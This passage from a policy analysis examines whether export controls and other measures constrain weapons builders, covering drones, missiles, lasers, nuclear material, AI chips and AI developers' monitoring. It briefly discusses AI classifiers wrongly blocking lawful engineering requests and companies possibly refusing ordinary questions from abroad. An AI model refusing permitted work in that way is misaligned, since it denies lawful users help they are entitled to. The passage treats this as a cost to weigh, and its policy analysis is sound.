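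In October 2025 Belgian authorities foiled a plot against elected officials, and a month later police in Queensland arrested seven people who had 20 kg of explosive material and a bomb mounted on a drone. Paterson and Khalil say such plots have increased sharply over five years, but they list cases without yearly totals. They also describe mostly failed plots, which police are most likely to hear about in advance. They don't mention anyone struggling to get a drone.

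Export controls hardly affect goods bought from a local shop because they apply when goods leave a country. Suppose a wholesaler imports 5,000 camera drones a year and a plotter buys one of them from a shop. Officials in the exporting country see only the wholesaler's order, perhaps months before the plotter's purchase. They could block all 5,000 drones, but they can't identify a customer who hasn't appeared yet. The final sale is domestic, so it doesn't require an export licence or go through customs.

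In a survey by the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism, UNOCT (2024), 14 of 21 governments reported that armed groups had bought drones or parts commercially, or tried to. Eleven reported smuggling, and ten reported that groups built or modified their own. The answers were voluntary and unverified, and they included failed attempts, but they are still good evidence that armed groups commonly try to get drones and parts through ordinary commercial purchases.

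Shops often can't tell investigators who bought a recovered drone. Conflict Armament Research examined 28 four-rotor drones that Iraqi forces had recovered from Islamic State between 2016 and 2019, and traced seven to independent distributors. One company in the Middle East had received two of the drones. It said it sold them individually to customers who paid cash, and it kept no record of customers or serial numbers. Only 10 of the 21 governments in the UN survey required shops to record drone sales by serial number.

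More ambitious purchases are easier to spot. In December 2014 a European company that sold payment systems to restaurants bought a small jet engine for €2,400 and asked the supplier to send it to the Middle East. The company belonged to a network buying drone parts for Islamic State. It could have bought a camera drone without seeming odd, but it had no obvious use for a jet engine, so a careful seller or export official had a reason to ask questions.

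3D printing lets builders avoid some purchases. Paterson and Khalil say it has "a lower floor of entry" than other new drone technologies, because printers are cheap and hobbyists share designs freely. A design file can also cross a border without passing through customs. UNOCT found little evidence of widespread printing in data it gathered in 2022 and 2023, but the Syrian group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham has since used printed parts to produce its own drones, so that finding may be out of date.

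Consumer 3D printers don't make motors, batteries or computer chips. To test what a builder needs, a European aviation authority tried to buy the parts for a large drone online and assemble it. It concluded that the electric motor was the most important part to control, but that people can get electric motors from almost any product. Controlling all electric motors would affect far more fans and power tools than drones.

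AI may help a small cell more than a state, because the cell has fewer skills. In March 2026 Paterson and Khalil wrote that autonomous navigation required advanced coding, testing facilities and specialist knowledge. The coding requirement already looks outdated, given how quickly Matt Smith got his tracking code. A plotter who needed as much outside help as Smith did would have to explain the project to strangers, which could increase the risk of arrest even if the help cost little.

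Terrorist drone plots may not keep failing. Rassler (2025), of the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy, argues that terrorist drone use stays fairly stable for long periods and then changes in bursts of rapid innovation. If that's right, a few years without a successful attack are weak evidence that the next few will be the same.

### What Resolution 1540 requires

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* is the main global rule on keeping weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors, meaning people or organisations that don't act under a state's lawful authority. It bars all states from supporting non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them, and requires all states to pass and enforce laws against such attempts.

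States must also secure the relevant materials, police their borders and control exports. Their rules must cover transit, trans-shipment and re-export, and include end-user controls and penalties. The resolution is weaker on control lists, which it only "calls upon" states to develop when necessary. According to Chatham House, the duty to maintain domestic controls applies to transfers to states as well as to private buyers. A Security Council committee monitors implementation, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says its current mandate runs until 30 November 2032.

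The resolution covers missiles, rockets and drones only if they can deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and are "specially designed" for that purpose. It does not cover conventional weapons, such as a drone built to carry ordinary explosives.

Export controls aimed at nuclear weapons may still help indirectly to constrain conventional ones. If a country controls a precision sensor because a nuclear missile might need it, a buyer who wants the sensor for a conventional missile needs the same licence. A motor for a hobby drone is unlikely to be on a control list. International rules forbid states to arm terrorists, but the United Nations Office of Counter-Terrorism (UNOCT) found no comprehensive, binding agreement on how armed groups acquire and use drones.

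### Scarce parts and common ones

Small drones have the least scarce inputs. Their supply is concentrated, with one Chinese company, DJI, holding about 70% of the world's consumer drone market, but they are still easy to buy because DJI sells to the public in large numbers. For controls to work, supply must be concentrated and someone must be willing to refuse buyers.

Long-range missiles need powerful motors and guidance systems that few suppliers make. This scarcity constrains armed groups without a sponsor more than those with a sponsor like Iran. It also constrains builders less if they care only about range, as the Shahed drone shows.

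High-energy laser weapons are even rarer. Karr and Trebes write that the US military spent many billions of dollars over six decades before lasers began to enter service. One programme put a very powerful laser on a Boeing 747, but the Defense Department cancelled it after finding its military role highly questionable. Karr and Trebes list 11 other countries, including Iran, that are pursuing directed-energy weapons. They list no armed groups.

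A small group with a good industrial laser would still have to hold the beam within a fraction of a metre of a weak spot on a moving target. AI might help with tracking software, but the group would also need precise optics and somewhere to test them, both of which are scarce. The same scarcity doesn't apply to weak lasers that only interfere with sensors.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of weapons that depend on a scarce input, because nobody can build one without enriched uranium or plutonium. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, describes how governments control nuclear material, dangerous biological agents and the ingredients of chemical weapons by tracking shipments, measuring quantities before and after transit, and sharing information about suspicious activity. The paper concludes that export controls "have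 helped make WMD catastrophes rare in history", and proposes similar controls on advanced AI chips.

The argument for component controls is strong for nuclear weapons. Producing fissile material takes large, expensive facilities, and there is little ordinary trade in which to hide it. A missing quantity can start an investigation even if nobody knows who took it.

But Hendrycks and colleagues don't separate the effect of export controls from other possible causes. Treaties, fear of retaliation and the difficulty of the work may also have kept these weapons rare. Controls haven't always succeeded. North Korea built nuclear weapons, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve agent in 1995, ten years after governments set up the Australia Group to control chemical weapons ingredients.

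Advanced AI chips resemble nuclear material in that few companies can make them, and a server full of them, like those Malaysian officers seized, is valuable enough to track individually. But unlike nuclear material, they have a huge civilian market, so smugglers have more lawful trade to hide in.

The argument mostly fails for mass-market electronics, which have many makers and easy substitutes. The carload of chips that Hong Kong Customs seized would be a tiny fraction of world trade, so nobody could count such parts as reliably as inspectors count nuclear material.

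Precision machine tools, missile motors and the best navigation sensors are scarce and expensive enough to justify individual checks, so a builder who needs one of them is exposed to controls even if every chip in the weapon is ordinary.

The table gives an overall judgement of how much component controls constrain each kind of builder. Confidence is lower for lasers, because there are few published cases, and for small cells trying to build advanced weapons, because cost and lack of skill would probably stop them before component controls did.

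| Builder | Small drones | Long-range missiles | High-energy laser weapons | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Slightly, mainly through higher prices (high confidence) | Moderately, through cost and delay (medium confidence) | Moderately, but much less with a domestic laser industry (low confidence) | Strongly, though a determined state may succeed (medium confidence) |
| Armed group with a state sponsor | Slightly, because parts come from many countries (medium confidence) | Strongly if the sponsor withholds key parts, otherwise slightly (medium confidence) | Strongly unless the sponsor supplies a complete weapon (low confidence) | Very strongly (high confidence) |
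| Small cell or individual | Hardly at all (high confidence) | Strongly, if the cell gets far enough to need the parts (medium confidence) | Strongly, if the cell gets far enough to need the parts (low confidence) | Very strongly (high confidence) |

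## Which changes could make the controls more effective?

New rules, better data or more cooperation might fix some of the controls' failures, though governments can do little about camera drones sold in local shops. Each change below addresses a different failure, and none has yet been properly tested against weapons builders.

| Change | Failure it addresses | Main cost to lawful users | Evidence so far |
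|---|---|---|---|
| Broader end-use controls | Unlisted parts usually need no licence | More checks on ordinary orders | Traced parts show the gap, not whether the change would close it |
| More accountable distributors | Manufacturers lose track of their parts | Record-keeping on cheap goods | Many traces lead to a few large distributors |
| AI-based risk targeting | Customs opens the wrong boxes | False alarms and delays | Projections, not trials |
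| Controls by supplier states such as China | Many parts come from outside the coalition | Licences for civilian drones | Rules too new to have results |
| Monitoring by AI developers | Design work doesn't pass through customs | Blocked requests and loss of privacy | Published bans, with no measured effect on weapons |

### End-use controls instead of longer lists

In the policy half of his report with Conflict Armament Research, David Hayes doubts that adding more parts to the control lists would work. He points out that the missile regime needs consensus among members that include Russia and the United States, and that drone technology changes faster than they can agree. Some governments have loosened controls on larger drones by reinterpreting the regime's rules on their own. Hayes thinks small drones and their parts are too common for export controls on them to be practical.

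Hayes proposes an additional end-use control covering both listed and unlisted items. Exporters would need a licence if they knew of a prohibited use, had been told of one or had reason to suspect one. Governments could begin with drone-related goods and add others later. They could apply the rule everywhere or only to certain destinations.

This would fill a gap in the existing catch-all controls, which mostly concern weapons of mass destruction and military use in countries under an arms embargo. Suppose a trader in a country without an embargo orders 200 drone motors, asks for delivery to a freight company and refuses to name the customer. A European distributor can usually ship them today. If the new rule covered attack drones, the refusal could be reason enough to require a licence. The rule would catch careful buyers less often than careless ones, because the distributor would probably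 suspect nothing if the trader had a convincing website and claimed that the motors were for crop-spraying drones.

Hayes says the UK could adopt such a rule fairly easily. The EU might find it harder, partly because its legal definition of an arms embargo leaves out the one on China, which predates the EU.

American experience is a reason not to rely on end-use controls. Until October 2022, US restrictions on many dual-use sales to China applied only if the seller knew the goods were for a prohibited military use or user. When the US government introduced broader restrictions on advanced chips, it acknowledged that the older approach had become less effective because sellers found it hard to tell civilian and military customers apart. CSIS cites a study of 24 public contracts for military AI systems in China. Nearly all the chips the researchers could identify were American designs, even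 though the buyers had openly advertised what they wanted.

Those buyers probably used shell companies. Former US officials told CSIS that the Russian or Chinese military can sometimes set one up in days, while investigators may need years to expose it. Lowering the legal standard from knowledge to suspicion would help only if the seller had a reason to suspect the buyer.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November, tries to deal with this by making exporters, data centres and chip factories investigate their customers, including the customers' indirect owners. It also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre if the exporter knows that the data centre will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries.

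As well as relying on these investigations, the Bureau of Industry and Security also requires a licence under the rule for sending such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters can qualify for an exemption. The law firm Morrison Foerster expects the rule to have major implications for many industries (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

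A seller can afford to investigate the owners of a company that orders a US$180,000 server, but not every buyer of a two-dollar voltage converter. Broader end-use controls therefore look most promising for motors, machine tools and other goods that are expensive or unusual enough to justify questioning the buyer. They wouldn't cover parts made in countries that don't adopt them, which Hayes calls a significant and growing problem.

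### More accountable distributors

A few large distributors handled many of the parts that investigators have traced to weapons, so better checks by those companies would affect many supply chains. Conflict Armament Research and Hayes want distributors to take more responsibility, but they don't draft a specific rule. A government could require distributors to record which customer bought each batch and to ask resellers for the same information. Manufacturers could also warn distributors when one of their parts is found in a weapon.

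The main objection to checking buyers is cost. Suppose a distributor makes a $20 profit on a $100 order, and checking the buyer takes $40 of staff time. Checking the buyer on every order would turn that profit into a $20 loss. Checking each customer once a year would cut the cost to $4 per order for a customer who places ten orders a year.

Regular customers would therefore take little work to check. A new customer with one small order would take more, so the distributor might turn such people away. That would hurt students, repair shops and small engineering companies, and a weapons builder could still try an online seller in a country without the rule. A minimum order value would reduce the harm, but it would also exempt someone building a single drone.

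Another problem with record-keeping is that the company paying for it gets little of the benefit. Hayes makes this point about the British controls on aircraft parts for Iran, where better records would mainly help later owners. This is a reasonable argument for making record-keeping a legal duty.

Hayes compares the British authorities' use of the Common High Priority List to a "failure to prevent" offence, under which a company can be guilty because it didn't take reasonable precautions. Parliament hasn't created such an offence for these exports, and he thinks most exporters are trying to comply. A clear legal duty, with a defence for companies that made sensible checks, would be fairer to exporters than the present uncertainty.

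### AI for customs and export-control officers

Better data could help even if the law stayed the same. CSIS proposed giving the US export-control bureau a knowledge graph, a database that stores companies, addresses and phone numbers as connected points. Machine learning would then look for suspicious connections across hundreds of billions of government and public records.

CSIS projected the gain in analysts' productivity but did not measure it in a trial at the bureau. The benefit would also depend on having enough agents to follow up the extra leads.

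In a fair trial, experienced officers and the software would each choose 500 consignments from the same traffic. Inspectors would open all 1,000 without knowing which method had chosen each one. They would also open 500 at random to see what both methods miss. But in the invented port with 10 illicit consignments among 100,000, a random sample of 500 would contain an average of only 0.05 illicit consignments. The trial would therefore have to run for years or count more common offences, such as false descriptions of goods.

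The software would also need good examples to learn from. Past seizures mostly involve companies and routes that officers already suspected, so a system trained on them could become very good at finding the same kind of smuggler. Recording the reason for every check, which the US bureau's specialists failed to do, would take little effort and give the software better examples.

Connecting so many records also creates a risk for lawful traders. Two companies may share a phone number because one supplies the other's engines, or because both use the same accountant. If the software flags an exporter by mistake, the exporter could face repeated delays without knowing why. Customs should therefore have an officer review each flag before holding goods, and let companies correct false information. The extra review would take time, but inspectors would open fewer harmless boxes.

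### China's new drone controls

China matters more than any other supplier because it accounts for about three-quarters of reported exports of priority goods to Russia. It never joined the missile regime, though it promised to restrict missile exports in line with the regime's rules. Some other countries outside the supplier groups follow the groups' control lists. Oman and the United Arab Emirates, for example, base their lists on Wassenaar's, according to Hayes.

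China changed its drone controls twice in 2026. On 5 August, it began case-by-case reviews of all exports of drones, key components and related technology on its dual-use list to the United States. These exports also no longer qualify for simplified licensing, according to Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S* (2026). The commerce ministry cited national security and non-proliferation.

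The circumstances of the review suggest a trade dispute. The Associated Press's *China announces countermeasures against Washington, including controls on drone exports* (2026) describes it as part of a package of measures against the United States. The ministry said it was responding to recent American restrictions, including a ban on imports of Chinese drones. On the same day it banned dealings with six American entities and, according to China Economic Review's *China hits US with countersanctions, drone restrictions* (2026), punished a seventh for helping the US communications regulator.

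The second change took effect on 18 November and isn't limited to one destination. *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026) lists goods that need export permission, including autopilots made for drones, certain drone engines, and aircraft that can fly out of the operator's sight for at least three hours. The rules also cover some radio equipment that lets one ground station control more than ten aircraft, which could make it harder to build a swarm.

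China made it easier to export some drones with shorter flight times. Exporters of these drones can get a certificate by filing information before each shipment. An editor quoted by Chen explains that drones that were once sensitive are now common in farming and power-line inspection.

If the controls are seen as a non-proliferation measure, China is doing what a responsible supplier should do. It has set technical thresholds, relaxed the rules for common civilian products and notified the governments with which it discusses export controls. It also says it will approve applications that meet its requirements. If the controls are seen as part of a trade rivalry, the licences let Beijing speed up sales to friendly countries and delay sales to others. Chen writes for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, and quotes no critics.

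The August measure fits the trade-rivalry reading much better because it singles out the United States and came with sanctions. The November rules fit the non-proliferation reading better, but they would also be useful in a trade dispute. Their effect on weapons depends on how officials decide applications for goods that may end up in Russia, and China has not published those decisions.

Recovered drones may show whether the controls work. Of the American chips in the Geran-4, the quickest to reach Ukraine took less than six months from the factory, so an effect could start to appear in wreckage from spring 2027. If the controls work, Chinese autopilots and engines should become rarer, or those found should have older manufacturing dates. General-purpose chips and converters would be a poor test because they aren't among the items Chen lists.

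The United States is pressing other countries to cooperate. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it may impose import restrictions or tighter licensing on countries whose governments tolerate evasion of its November chip rule. Malaysia is one of the five countries that now face a licence requirement, even though it had introduced its own controls and seized two shipments of AI servers. If countries conclude that publicising seizures brings more restrictions, they may become less willing to share what they find.

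### What AI developers can do

An AI developer may see a weapons builder's conversations with its model, which customs officers never see. Anthropic has introduced new classifiers, automated systems that detect and block requests about weapons development and powerful explosives. When the company finds a weapons project, it bans every account it can link to the people involved. It also shares information with other AI companies and authorities where it considers this appropriate.

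Anthropic could do more for export controls by sharing what it finds than through the bans. It saw what the Moscow procurement manager wanted to buy, which suppliers he approached and how the orders might reach Russia. A European distributor might have seen only a polite request for a quote. In the invented port, a good tip helped more than doubling the number of inspections, and this kind of information could provide such a tip. However, Anthropic doesn't report that any government stopped a shipment because of its findings.

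Banning a user from an AI model delays them, but it doesn't undo the help the model has already given. Anthropic blocked many of the Yemen group's requests but not all of them, and the group kept the software it had already made. In one of the company's biological misuse cases, the operator of a banned platform regained access within days.

Anthropic expects the classifiers to make mistakes because weapons and civilian products often need the same engineering. Code that keeps a crop-spraying drone steady in the wind can do the same for an attack drone. If 20 out of a million engineering requests concerned a weapon, and a classifier wrongly blocked 0.1% of the others, it would block about 1,000 lawful requests. A drone company whose requests were wrongly blocked every week would have good reason to use a different model.

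Monitoring also means examining what customers write. In the procurement case, this let Anthropic describe internal briefings, tender documents and correspondence about an order. That was valuable evidence, but an innocent engineering company would not want outsiders reading its unreleased designs. Banning every linked account can also cut off lawful work, such as the Russian drone-swarm team's ordinary freelance projects. A developer can reduce the harm by having people review serious cases and letting users appeal.

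None of these measures works on open-weight models that people run on their own computers. Anthropic warns that the gap between these models and the best closed ones "should not be mistaken for safety" and calls for research into making open models safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells closed models, but the results for simple drone tasks support the argument.

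Controls on the largest AI models would miss some military AI because it is too small. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes Ukrainian models with only millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models. These models run on computers roughly one-fourteenth as powerful as a leading AI chip.

Gupta and Reddie propose defining weaponisation by intent and demonstrated ability instead of computing power, and regularly testing models on relevant tasks. This would give regulators a better idea of which models matter for weapons, but would not let them recall a model that people had already downloaded.

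### Can AI advice count as controlled technology?

Export controls can probably cover some AI advice, because export law also applies to technical information. In principle, a controlled design is still controlled if an AI model wrote it. Whether the controls apply depends mainly on what the answer contains and who receives it.

The EU, the United States and Canada usually exempt published information, so general engineering explanations are unlikely to be controlled. Munitions lists also cover technology for weapons themselves, so missile guidance code raises a more serious legal question than help with soldering.

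The controls are hardest to apply when an AI's answer combines published facts into a detailed design that nobody has published. It is unclear how the public-domain exemption would apply, or whether the user or the AI company would be the exporter. A narrow rule would leave most useful advice uncontrolled, but companies might respond to a broad one by refusing ordinary engineering questions from abroad.

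Governments have so far focused on models rather than individual answers. In January 2025, the US government issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), this was the first US rule to put export controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It exempted open-weight models and any closed models less powerful than the best open ones, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains.

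Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to GAO. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule. Gupta and Reddie note that the department objected to the burden on industry and the harm to diplomatic relations, but did not discuss the weapons risks. The regulation remained in place after the announcement, so companies had to decide how much risk to take by ignoring it, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the rule in November 2026 and said it had never been enforced.

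The US government still has the power to control AI models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including those living in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski report that using American software remotely from abroad had not generally counted as an export before. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

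Access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July. The government was reportedly concerned about hacking, not conventional weapons. Its order covered the models regardless of what people asked them, so it didn't settle whether a particular answer is controlled technology. It also showed how much a broad restriction can harm lawful users, since some businesses lost access to the models in the middle of their work.

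China has proposed a narrower approach. A draft catalogue from October 2026 adds 23 AI technologies to its export restrictions and bans, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The draft distinguishes transferring technology from providing access to a service, and leaves some digital services outside its controls on large models, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). The government says the revision is routine and not aimed at any country, Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports.

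The Chinese draft would restrict exports of models with more than two trillion parameters, but Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that it exempts models already released openly and gives future open releases automatic licences. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, but it would be exempt because its developer has already released it openly. Neither the abandoned American rule nor the Chinese draft would have stopped people from downloading open-weight models.

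The history of encryption suggests why governments might hesitate to restrict open-weight AI models. In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of strong encryption as a munition. The knowledge spread anyway through academic papers and free software, and the government had dropped most of the restrictions by 2000. Woodward and Rogoyski see the same problem with open-weight models, which are just as easy to copy. The comparison is less discouraging for weapons, because someone who copies an AI model still needs motors, sensors and a place to test them, whereas encryption software was ready to use once copied.
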